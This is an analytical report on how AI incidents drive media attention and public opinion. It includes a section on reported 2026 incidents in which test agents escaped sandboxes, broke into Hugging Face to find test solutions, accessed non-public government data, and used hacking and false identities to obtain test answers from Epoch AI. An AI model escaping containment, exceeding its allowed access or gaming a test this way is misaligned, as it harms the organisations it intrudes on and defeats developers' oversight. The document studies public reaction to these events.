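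AI incidents also compete for coverage with the AI stories that editors already favor. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in AI articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, a category that includes job losses, were the most common, and risks from how people interact with AI systems got little attention. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a 27-country study by the same researchers, ranked existential risks fifth of six categories. A crime committed with AI therefore fits a story that right-leaning outlets already tell, while journalists would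 have to explain a loss of control over AI almost from scratch. Both samples end before the incidents of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed this pattern.

### Blaming AI without finding a culprit

The best evidence from AI incidents suggests that people do not stay angry for longer when they know which company is responsible. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The database's editors had tagged 48 incidents as having drawn a response, defined as an official statement by whoever built or operated the system. However, 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not fit that definition, and many of them recorded reactions from victims, parents or lawmakers.

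About 15% of incidents in which nobody knew who had built or operated the system drew a response, compared with about 4% of those in which one known organization had done both. These rates are calculated from each group's share of the database. Incidents with no known culprit made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses, while incidents with a single known organization made up nearly 45% and 33%. The 15% rate is based on about 14 incidents, and the database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023, when faked images were becoming common. Four-fifths of the cases with no known culprit involved deepfakes, so the difference could have as much to do with deepfakes as with anonymity.

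For an event to be attributable to AI, people need to recognize that AI was involved, but they don't need to know who was responsible. A fake nude photograph of a classmate obviously comes from AI, so people can blame the technology even if nobody knows which student made it or with which app. Richards and colleagues suggest that victims and their families demanded new laws because there was no one to hold to account.

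A known culprit might even shorten an episode. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended all its self-driving operations and regulators in several states investigated. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reported incidents with self-driving cars jumped after that death and after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, but returned to their usual level within six to twelve months each time. Deepfake incidents, adjusted for media attention and the spread of the tools, rose in March 2022 and were still high 43 months later. They argue that no company or regulator can recall software that anonymous users have already copied thousands of times. But new deepfakes also kept appearing, and each could renew people's concern on its own.

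Repetition can move the blame from a person to a machine. Commentators usually blame the driver when a car on autopilot crashes. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, the third reported crash of this kind into an emergency vehicle, journalists asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. Careless driving is a less plausible explanation for a third similar crash than for a single one.

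People are worse at recognizing failures they can't see. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Megan Li, Wendy Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 American adults about 24 invented situations based on real incidents and personal anecdotes. Half of the versions described only how someone was using a chatbot, and participants had to say what might go wrong. More than a quarter named false statements by the chatbot, and a similar share named poor answers. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or improper data collection.

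Participants also based their ideas about harm mostly on the setting. Two of the situations illustrated the same fault, a failure of common sense, but people thought of injury when the chatbot suggested a recipe with nuts for a guest with an allergy, and of misinformation when it got a trivia question wrong. If this also holds outside surveys, people who hear of deaths in a hospital will probably think first of the ways hospitals fail.

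Li and colleagues then asked who should deal with the potential harms of AI. Participants could name anyone, and 48.9% named the government or regulators, 46.7% AI companies and 11.6% users. The question was about who should fix the problems, not who is to blame, and the sample was unusual because 93% already used such tools. Even so, the answers suggest that few people would excuse the industry by blaming careless users, and that people would quickly complain about the government as well after an incident widely attributed to AI.

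### Do people care more about victims they can name?

The standard evidence that people respond more to one identified victim than to statistics comes from *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. They paid people five dollars to fill in a survey about something else, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing starvation. Others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. People who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of her story.

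In another of the experiments, participants first read that people give more to identified victims. This lowered gifts to Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but hardly changed gifts to the statistical victims, which went from $1.17 to $1.26.

Later research makes the effect look much smaller. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 tests by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The effect was clearer when the victim was a single child, shown in a photograph, who was poor through no fault of their own. In a 2023 paper, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 people and found no effect. They also found signs that journals had published mostly the tests that found an effect. Their participants only imagined donating, so there could still be a weak effect on real donations.

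Each of these experiments measures a single decision made within minutes of reading a letter. They can't show that a named victim keeps a country concerned for a year, so the Rokia result alone doesn't justify a high rating for victim profile.

There is better evidence that victims' resemblance to the audience matters. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage on American television. Some of that gap may reflect where the networks had reporters. But Americans also have more historical and family ties to Eastern Europe than to most African countries, and networks want stories their viewers will watch.

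Companies seem to respond to different victims than the public does. Microsoft responded with a blog post when its chatbot Tay published racist and antisemitic messages in 2016, but opened an official inquiry within a month of a different incident, which harmed an organization. Richards and colleagues call the pattern tentative, and companies may respond this way only because organizations have lawyers. Few people would feel sorry for a company that lost its trade secrets, even if other companies took the loss seriously.

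### Groups that keep using an event

Having a named victim may matter most because it gives campaigners and journalists someone to return to. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had been sharing AI-generated nude images of their female classmates. The story could easily have faded, because the police had no images to examine and the fakes dated from the summer, outside the school's direct responsibility. But parents wrote to each other and organized meetings, and a 14-year-old who said she was among more than 30 victims started a website and a charity. She and her mother met lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey promised new criminal laws, and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress reintroduced a bill against such images.

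In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared four kinds of disaster and found that organized groups had the same influence in these much larger events. Greater damage and more news coverage were both associated with more attention to the problem, but the internal politics of each field also made a substantial difference, according to the summary of his findings in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*.

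Earthquakes and hurricanes are the clearest comparison, because nobody can be blamed for causing either. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the book, earthquakes mainly led to debate about how to limit the damage from the next one, while hurricanes led to debate about relief for the victims. Birkland attributed this to a broad, united coalition that formed around earthquake policy. Its members wanted safer buildings and better research, and every new earthquake helped their case. Demand for relief is more temporary, because it mostly ends when the money arrives.

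People can assign blame for oil spills and nuclear accidents, so a convincing story about the cause matters more. When the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, pictures of dying seabirds made the damage hard to dispute. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, after more than a decade of deadlock over oil-spill liability. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no comparable damage that people could see, so when opponents of nuclear power said it proved that reactors were dangerous, the industry could reply that the containment building had worked.

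Groups can also use their influence to end a story. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland reports that after such events some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. His later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, lists advocacy groups among the conditions for turning awareness into policy, along with media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, and existing policy ideas. AI companies have plenty of money and expertise for containing an issue, so an incident whose victims are not organized is less likely to keep the public concerned.

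Birkland studied policymakers' attention, which a determined group can hold after most people have stopped worrying, so the link to public concern is less direct. Such groups are not a fifth criterion here because they are a reaction to an incident, not one of its properties. But they are a good reason to expect that concern about two incidents with equal scores could last for very different lengths of time.

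### What incident databases can and can't show

Incident counts are a poor basis for comparing the eight types because incident databases depend on the news coverage that the comparison is supposed to explain. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database almost entirely from English-language media reports, so a harm that journalists ignore usually won't appear in it, however common it is.

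Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where the database can be checked against another source, because California law requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents. The monthly numbers had a correlation of only 0.12, so one series accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late reporting did not improve the correlation much. The database also includes Teslas with human drivers and a few incidents outside California, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a weak correlation.

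The database doesn't measure attention well either. Each incident has between one and 58 reports attached, and the database's designers hoped this number would show how much interest the incident attracted. Richards and colleagues found that the number often depends on a single contributor's effort. One contributor said they stopped looking when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

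News coverage can also raise the incident counts that lead to more coverage. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran an article based on the post, under a headline that described the post as a study and the fraud as "industrial". Articles like that alert readers and editors to similar cases, some of which are added to the database, so the next count is higher even if the number of frauds has not changed.

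A database can still show that a kind of incident has happened, who was involved and what people did about it, as it does for the Westfield case. It can't show how often such incidents happen, whether they are becoming more common per user, or how worried people are.

### A scoring rule for the eight types

Each type of incident gets a rating from 1 to 5 on every criterion. The ratings assume a case serious enough to lead the national news. If the harm comes as many small losses, the scale rating is based on the total over a year, and the visibility rating reflects how thinly those losses are spread.

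| Criterion | Rating of 1 | Rating of 3 | Rating of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | No deaths, and losses of $10 million or less | About 10 deaths, or losses of about $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or more, or losses of $100 billion or more |
| Visibility | Only specialists can tell that anything went wrong | People understand the harm once someone explains it, but there is little to show | Pictures, recordings or direct experience make the harm obvious |
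| Attributability | Most people would blame something else, even after an investigation | Most people would accept AI's role after an investigation, but another explanation remains plausible | AI's role is clear from the first reports |
| Victim profile | No victims the public can identify or feel sorry for | Real victims, but anonymous, unlike most of the audience or partly blamed for what happened | Named victims whom almost everyone considers blameless and can identify with |

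Ratings of 2 and 4 cover cases in between. The scale rating is the higher of an incident's ratings for deaths and for money. Each step from 2 upward means roughly ten times as much harm, because an incident that kills 1,000 people is much more shocking than one that kills ten, but probably not 100 times more.

There are two reasonable ways to combine the ratings. The *arithmetic mean* adds the four and divides by 4, so a high rating on one criterion can fully make up for a low rating on another. The *geometric mean* multiplies the four and takes the fourth root, which penalizes uneven ratings. Two invented incidents show the difference:

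| Incident | Scale | Visibility | Attributability | Victim profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | (5 + 5 + 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 4.0 | fourth root of 125 = 3.3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | (3 + 3 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3.5 | fourth root of 144 = 3.5 |

Incident A is a visible disaster with sympathetic victims, but hardly anyone connects it with AI. It ranks first by the arithmetic mean and second by the geometric mean, so one very low rating is enough to reverse the order. The geometric mean is more realistic in this example, because people who blame a disaster on something other than AI will mostly worry about that instead. It is less obviously right when the low rating is for scale, because the Westfield case killed nobody and cost little money but still led to a campaign and a bill in Congress.

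The geometric mean is also very sensitive to changes in low ratings. Raising Incident A's attributability from 1 to 2 would increase its geometric mean from 3.3 to 4.0, putting it ahead of Incident B, but would increase its arithmetic mean only from 4.0 to 4.25. The 1s and 2s are therefore the first ratings to check for anyone who disagrees with the ranking.

All the ratings are judgments. The studies support the choice of criteria, but they do not provide the rating anchors or show that the four criteria deserve equal weight. Two careful people could easily differ by a point on any one rating, which would change the arithmetic mean by 0.25, so a gap of that size between two types is too small to determine which ranks higher.

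## Did the AI agents that escaped tests in 2026 change public opinion?

In 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of *containment lapses*, in which an AI system under test or development acts on outside systems that its developer meant to keep it away from. The most serious came in July, when agents from one AI company broke into another. Nobody is known to have been injured in any of them, so they help show how far alarm about AI can spread without visible harm. National polls found little or no change in opinion after the July break-in. Most people in a set of focus groups that summer hadn't heard of it, although many were horrified once they had.

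### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to run the test in a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from outside systems, but agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents worked out that the platform might hold material related to the test, including solutions, and went looking for it instead of doing the task. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents from July 9 to 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and the agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part.

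The public learned of this in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own system had carried it out. In a fuller account published on August 26, OpenAI said several models were involved, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and called the incident a "warning shot".

The direct damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to tests of this kind, and reported no effect on the other models and datasets it offers to the public. The incident was alarming because hundreds of agents had attacked a company and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first.

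### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to the state's lawsuit. Most of the incidents may have harmed no one. California cites incidents involving a software code repository, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and OpenAI's own research systems.

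In one case from June, OpenAI models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, including a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California makes this allegation in a complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in.

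Other companies had lapses too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in the summer that its systems had got into outside organizations during tests. Reports about Meta mostly concern its Muse agent reading employees' private messages, which is a failure in ordinary use rather than an escape from a test.

The October episode with Google's Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify because Google didn't run the test. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, gave Gemini agents an impossible task to see whether they would behave as OpenAI's agents had in July. The agents tried to hack the live website of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. They also searched it for passwords and used false identities to ask its staff for test answers. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI reported on November 13 that the agents had reached the site three times but got no private data. According to Daily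 Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, the testers had often told the agents never to stop or give up. Epoch AI didn't know about the first experiment beforehand. People who hear the whole story could reasonably blame the testers.

### Which polls can show an effect

The break-in is a rough *natural experiment*, meaning that researchers can compare opinion before and after an event they didn't arrange. This only works if pollsters asked the same question before and after July 16. Surprisingly few of the AI polls published in the second half of 2026 meet that condition.

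Several polls published after the break-in had asked their questions before it. Pew Research Center has the longest series, and has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. Its most recent interviews took place from June 22 to 28, and Pew published results on August 18, in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and more in September. In that survey, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) points out that this ratio is more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021. Pew changed how it introduced the question after the first survey but treats the results as one trend. Because the last interviews ended less than two weeks before the break-in, Pew's next survey will have an unusually good baseline.

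Two other surveys also collected their data too early. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked some of the same questions in winter and summer for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI acknowledged its role. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, conducted in the spring, AI entered the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process in third place. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported these results in October, so readers could mistake them for a reaction to the summer's events.

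Other polls were clearly taken after the break-in, but no earlier results have been published to compare them with. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that in mid-September most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. The AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, so the concern about control may not be a response to the escaped agents.

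In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking, according to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. They may have been thinking of the July break-in, but the question also covers ordinary criminals who hack with AI's help. Without an earlier result for the same question, nobody can tell whether the share rose.

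| Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Usable comparison across the break-in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew (Roser) | June 22–28 | No, ended before it |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | No, almost entirely before it |
| Chapman (Marketplace) | Spring | No, ended before it |
| CBS/YouGov (CBS News) | September 16–18 | No earlier figure |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Reported October 8 | No earlier figure |
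| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | October 9–13 | No earlier figure |
| Reuters/Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Four days to September 20 | Partial, since August also came after it |
| Quinnipiac University | September | Yes, with March |

### Did opinion move?

The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac University's question about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm had risen 11 points to 55% by March 2026, and was 53% in September, about two months after the break-in. The share expecting more good was 34% both times.

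The polls could still have missed a small rise. The March figure has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's margin is the same, the margin for the difference between the two is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The true change since March could therefore be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. That range allows for a modest effect from the break-in, but not for anything like the previous year's 11-point rise.

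Most of the recent growth in pessimism about AI evidently came before any company's agents made the news for escaping. Part of it came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion in Quinnipiac University's data fell from 18% to 11% between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup also found an increase, and it did its interviews in early May, before the break-in.

The rise in concern about AI in Reuters/Ipsos polling from August to September may be sampling error. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.2 points, which is larger than the 3-point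 rise.

August is also the wrong starting point, because the public had known about the break-in since July. Comparing August with September measures the effect of events between the two polls, such as the resignations and warnings of early September, and misses any increase the break-in had already caused by August. A poll question about losing control of AI has a better starting point, August 2025, which was nearly a year before the break-in. In October, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025.

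In the same September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is little evidence that concern has risen, even though it is about double YouGov's last figure, because the two pollsters used different questions and methods. YouGov asked about concern that AI would cause the end of the human race, and found 46% concerned in April 2023 and 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reports. "Could potentially threaten" is much easier to agree with than "will cause the end of", and Quinnipiac interviews people by phone, while YouGov surveys them online. YouGov's own figure also fell by 10 points without any single incident to explain the change.

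The break-in didn't make autonomous AI the main worry either. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. A third is still a large share for a danger most people had seen only in films, and it may have been lower in the spring. But if the July incident had changed how most Americans think about AI, more of them would probably have chosen autonomous agents.

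A poll measured how important AI was to voters before the escapes, but there has been no follow-up. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Jain describes this poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on June 3. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction was likely, 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Repeating those questions would show whether the escapes changed how much the danger matters to people who already believed in it. AI still ranked low in October's midterm polls, which suggests that any change was small.

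In a November Reuters/Ipsos survey, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An October AP-NORC poll had found 67% disapproval among all adults. The lower November figure doesn't mean that people had calmed down, because the polls covered different groups and 18% of the November respondents neither approved nor disapproved. Neither poll separates anger about escaped agents from dislike of Trump.

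### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Even a clear rise between August and September would have had several possible causes. Early in September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown, and 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed that news. Disputes over data centers were also growing as the midterm elections approached. Some of the warnings were partly responses to the escapes, so the Hugging Face break-in may have influenced opinion indirectly, through people who never mentioned the company.

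These other events weaken the claim that the break-in raised concern, because nearly all of them should also have made people more worried. Quinnipiac's September figure reflects the combined effect of the break-in, the resignation and the executives' warnings, and it was still no higher than in March. If the break-in had a large effect, something else must have reduced concern by a similar amount at the same time.

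Party politics could have hidden a change in public opinion. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", which might have reassured some Republicans while the same news alarmed Democrats. Those shifts would cancel out in a national average. In the October ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 24% of Republicans. But Pew had already found Democrats more concerned than Republicans in June, by 56% to 49%, so the party gap was not new.

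Lack of awareness is a better explanation. The effect of a story on a national poll is roughly the share of people who heard it multiplied by the average change among those people. If 30% of adults had heard of the break-in and the share of them expecting harm rose by 10 points, the national figure would rise by only 3 points, which two ordinary polls can't reliably detect. The break-in could therefore have strongly affected the people who knew about it without visibly changing the national averages.

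### What happened when people heard the story

The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Most participants had not heard about Hugging Face before their session, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The first two sessions took place on July 28 and 29, a week after OpenAI admitted its role, and the other two on August 13 and 20, more than three weeks after the admission.

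In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in, and it reports that this had a sizable persuasive effect. Dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real to participants, and many were horrified.

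This evidence bears on the dispute over warning shots, in which critics argue that an event can't warn people who have no way to make sense of it. The participants made sense of the break-in by comparing it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These comparisons weren't spontaneous, because the new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. But a Minnesota truck driver also mentioned *The Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him for its article on the AP-NORC poll. If someone tells them the story, people may therefore find an escaped AI agent easier to picture than its position on the psychometric map suggests.

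The study can't show how large the effect was. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any dial scores in its summary. Between rounds, it also added the break-in and the references to science fiction to the script, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had scored badly, with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Any of these changes could have made the whole script more persuasive. The order probably helped too, because participants heard about familiar problems such as lost jobs and harm to children before the break-in.

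Engagious doesn't say who commissioned the work, but its summary recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so it was evidently written for people campaigning for regulation. The firm also tested a script in favor of rapid AI development, but says the script contained many weak arguments. A skilled opponent of regulation might have told participants that the agents took almost nothing and that the companies had fixed the problem.

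The break-in story may not have been needed to win political support either. In the first round, before Engagious added the story, participants already supported all six policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. The story made an extreme danger more believable to people who already wanted stricter rules.

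Participants also gave their reactions within minutes of hearing the story, and nobody has reported asking them again. The study is therefore evidence that an escape can frighten people, but it doesn't show whether the fear lasts.

### How the lawsuits revived the story

In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about the break-in. On November 16, four months after Hugging Face's first disclosure, he sued the company. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, which under state law is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

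The suit put the July incident back into the news and linked it to others. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The case may also bring out internal documents. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, so the case could produce news for as long as OpenAI contests it.

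The penalties alone are unlikely to make the lawsuit a landmark. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 lapses as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be much higher if the court treated every misled customer as a separate violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

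OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a good legal defense, but it gives people a reason to worry about the whole industry when they might otherwise have blamed one careless company.

A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed their own suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a pause in AI development (*Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, in the Russian trade publication Sostav, 2026). Organized groups like these kept some earlier disasters in front of policymakers, and their suit doesn't depend on OpenAI's record alone.

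However, most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026 have nothing to do with escaped agents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other states had already sued over allegations that ChatGPT harmed children, deceived adults, and encouraged suicide and violence. Attorneys general in those states can describe particular people who were hurt. Daily Caller News Foundation describes California as one of a dozen states suing over OpenAI's alleged lack of safety measures, which makes it sound as if the break-in led to all the lawsuits.

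Bonta has no individual victims to describe. His nuisance claim depends on what unsafe testing could do to businesses, public institutions and internet users. Campaigners for tighter control of AI testing have the same difficulty, because there is no patient who missed an operation and no parent to speak at a hearing. News outlets can cover the break-in again whenever the court meets, but they will mostly have logs and company statements to report.

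More escapes could keep the public concerned even if nobody is harmed, because 80 losses of control are harder to dismiss as bad luck than one, as with the Tesla crashes on Autopilot. But if agents keep escaping and nothing terrible follows, people may instead come to see escapes as routine software faults. The 2026 polls cover too short a period to show which is happening.

### How escapes from tests score

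The ratings below are for a lapse like the Hugging Face break-in, with no injuries and little direct loss.

| Criterion | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 1 | No known deaths or large financial losses |
| Visibility | 3 | Focus-group participants grasped the danger once they heard the story, but there is almost nothing to show |
| Attributability | 5 | AI agents carried out the attack, and their developer said so within days |
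| Victim profile | 1 | The main victim was a technology company |

The arithmetic mean is (1 + 3 + 5 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.5, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of 15, or about 2.0. The attributability rating is the most certain, although a case like the Gemini test, where people had pushed the agents to keep trying, might deserve a 4. The visibility rating is based on small focus groups from a single firm.

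The victim profile rating would be the easiest to change. The Australian case involved a health insurance portal. If agents exposed patients' medical records and those patients then came forward, a 3 would be reasonable even if financial losses stayed small. That change alone would raise the arithmetic mean to 3.0 and the geometric mean to 2.6.

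## Why does chatbot harm to children hold attention?

In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Two years later parents were still bringing similar cases, several state governments had also sued, and New York and California had passed laws on chatbots and minors. These cases have a victim with a name and a family, unlike the incidents with escaped agents in 2026. But establishing that a chatbot caused a death is much harder than establishing who broke into Hugging Face.

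### From one lawsuit to new laws

Character.AI's users talk to invented characters, most of them made by other users. Setzer developed a deep relationship with some of these characters before he died by suicide in early 2024. His mother, Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her main claims, which were that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and didn't respond adequately when Setzer expressed thoughts of self-harm.

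The next prominent case involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose product with far more users. In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The federal government reacted within weeks. On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion-like chatbots and limit harm to children. Five days later Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee.

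That autumn Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google settled Garcia's case and four others, on terms not immediately available. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But the company had also struggled to make money and lost its founders and dozens of employees to Google.

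Chatbot harm stayed in the news after the settlements because other plaintiffs were already suing. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January and released an unredacted version of the complaint in October, so one lawsuit made news twice. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that nobody has explained how the chats in that complaint were produced. Florida had sued OpenAI by June, and eight states followed in October. Wilkins's *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over its Gemini chatbot in November. She had not attempted suicide, so by then a case could make the news without a death.

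Lawmakers acted at about the same time. According to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), California passed a law in September that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit. On October 28, New York banned 12 kinds of chatbot behavior with minors, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to be a real person. According to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026), the ban takes effect on January 1, 2027, and companies could be fined up to $25,000 per violation.

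No jury has yet ruled on the central claim. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* calls the January settlement a "final verdict", but no jury decided that case, and no verdict against a chatbot maker appears to have followed.

### How the cases keep returning to the news

Local coverage of even the deadliest American attacks falls back to its usual level after about ten days, so interest in a single lawsuit would probably fade quickly too. Search data suggest that interest in the early chatbot cases did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) plots worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in April 2023 (after the death of a man in Belgium), October 2024 (when Garcia sued) and August 2025 (when the Raines sued). Those peaks were 18 and 10 months apart, but in 2026 a new suit,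 settlement or law arrived in most months, which left people much less time to forget.

Each new case also gives reporters a person to interview. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI in October. His father blames OpenAI's freedom to talk with children. "I can no longer talk to mine," he said in a statement quoted in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Anyone can understand that without knowing how a chatbot works. Experiments have found that identifying a victim has a weak effect on donations, so a name alone probably doesn't hold public attention. A parent who testifies, gives interviews and starts a foundation, as the Habibs have done, can hold it for years.

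The chatbot also leaves a written record of what it and the child said to each other. A lawyer can read the conversation aloud in court, and a newspaper can print a few lines of it. The transcripts are in ordinary language, so the public can understand them without help, whereas investigators had to interpret the records of the Hugging Face break-in. Plane crashes and contaminated medicines don't usually leave a record of the victims' own words.

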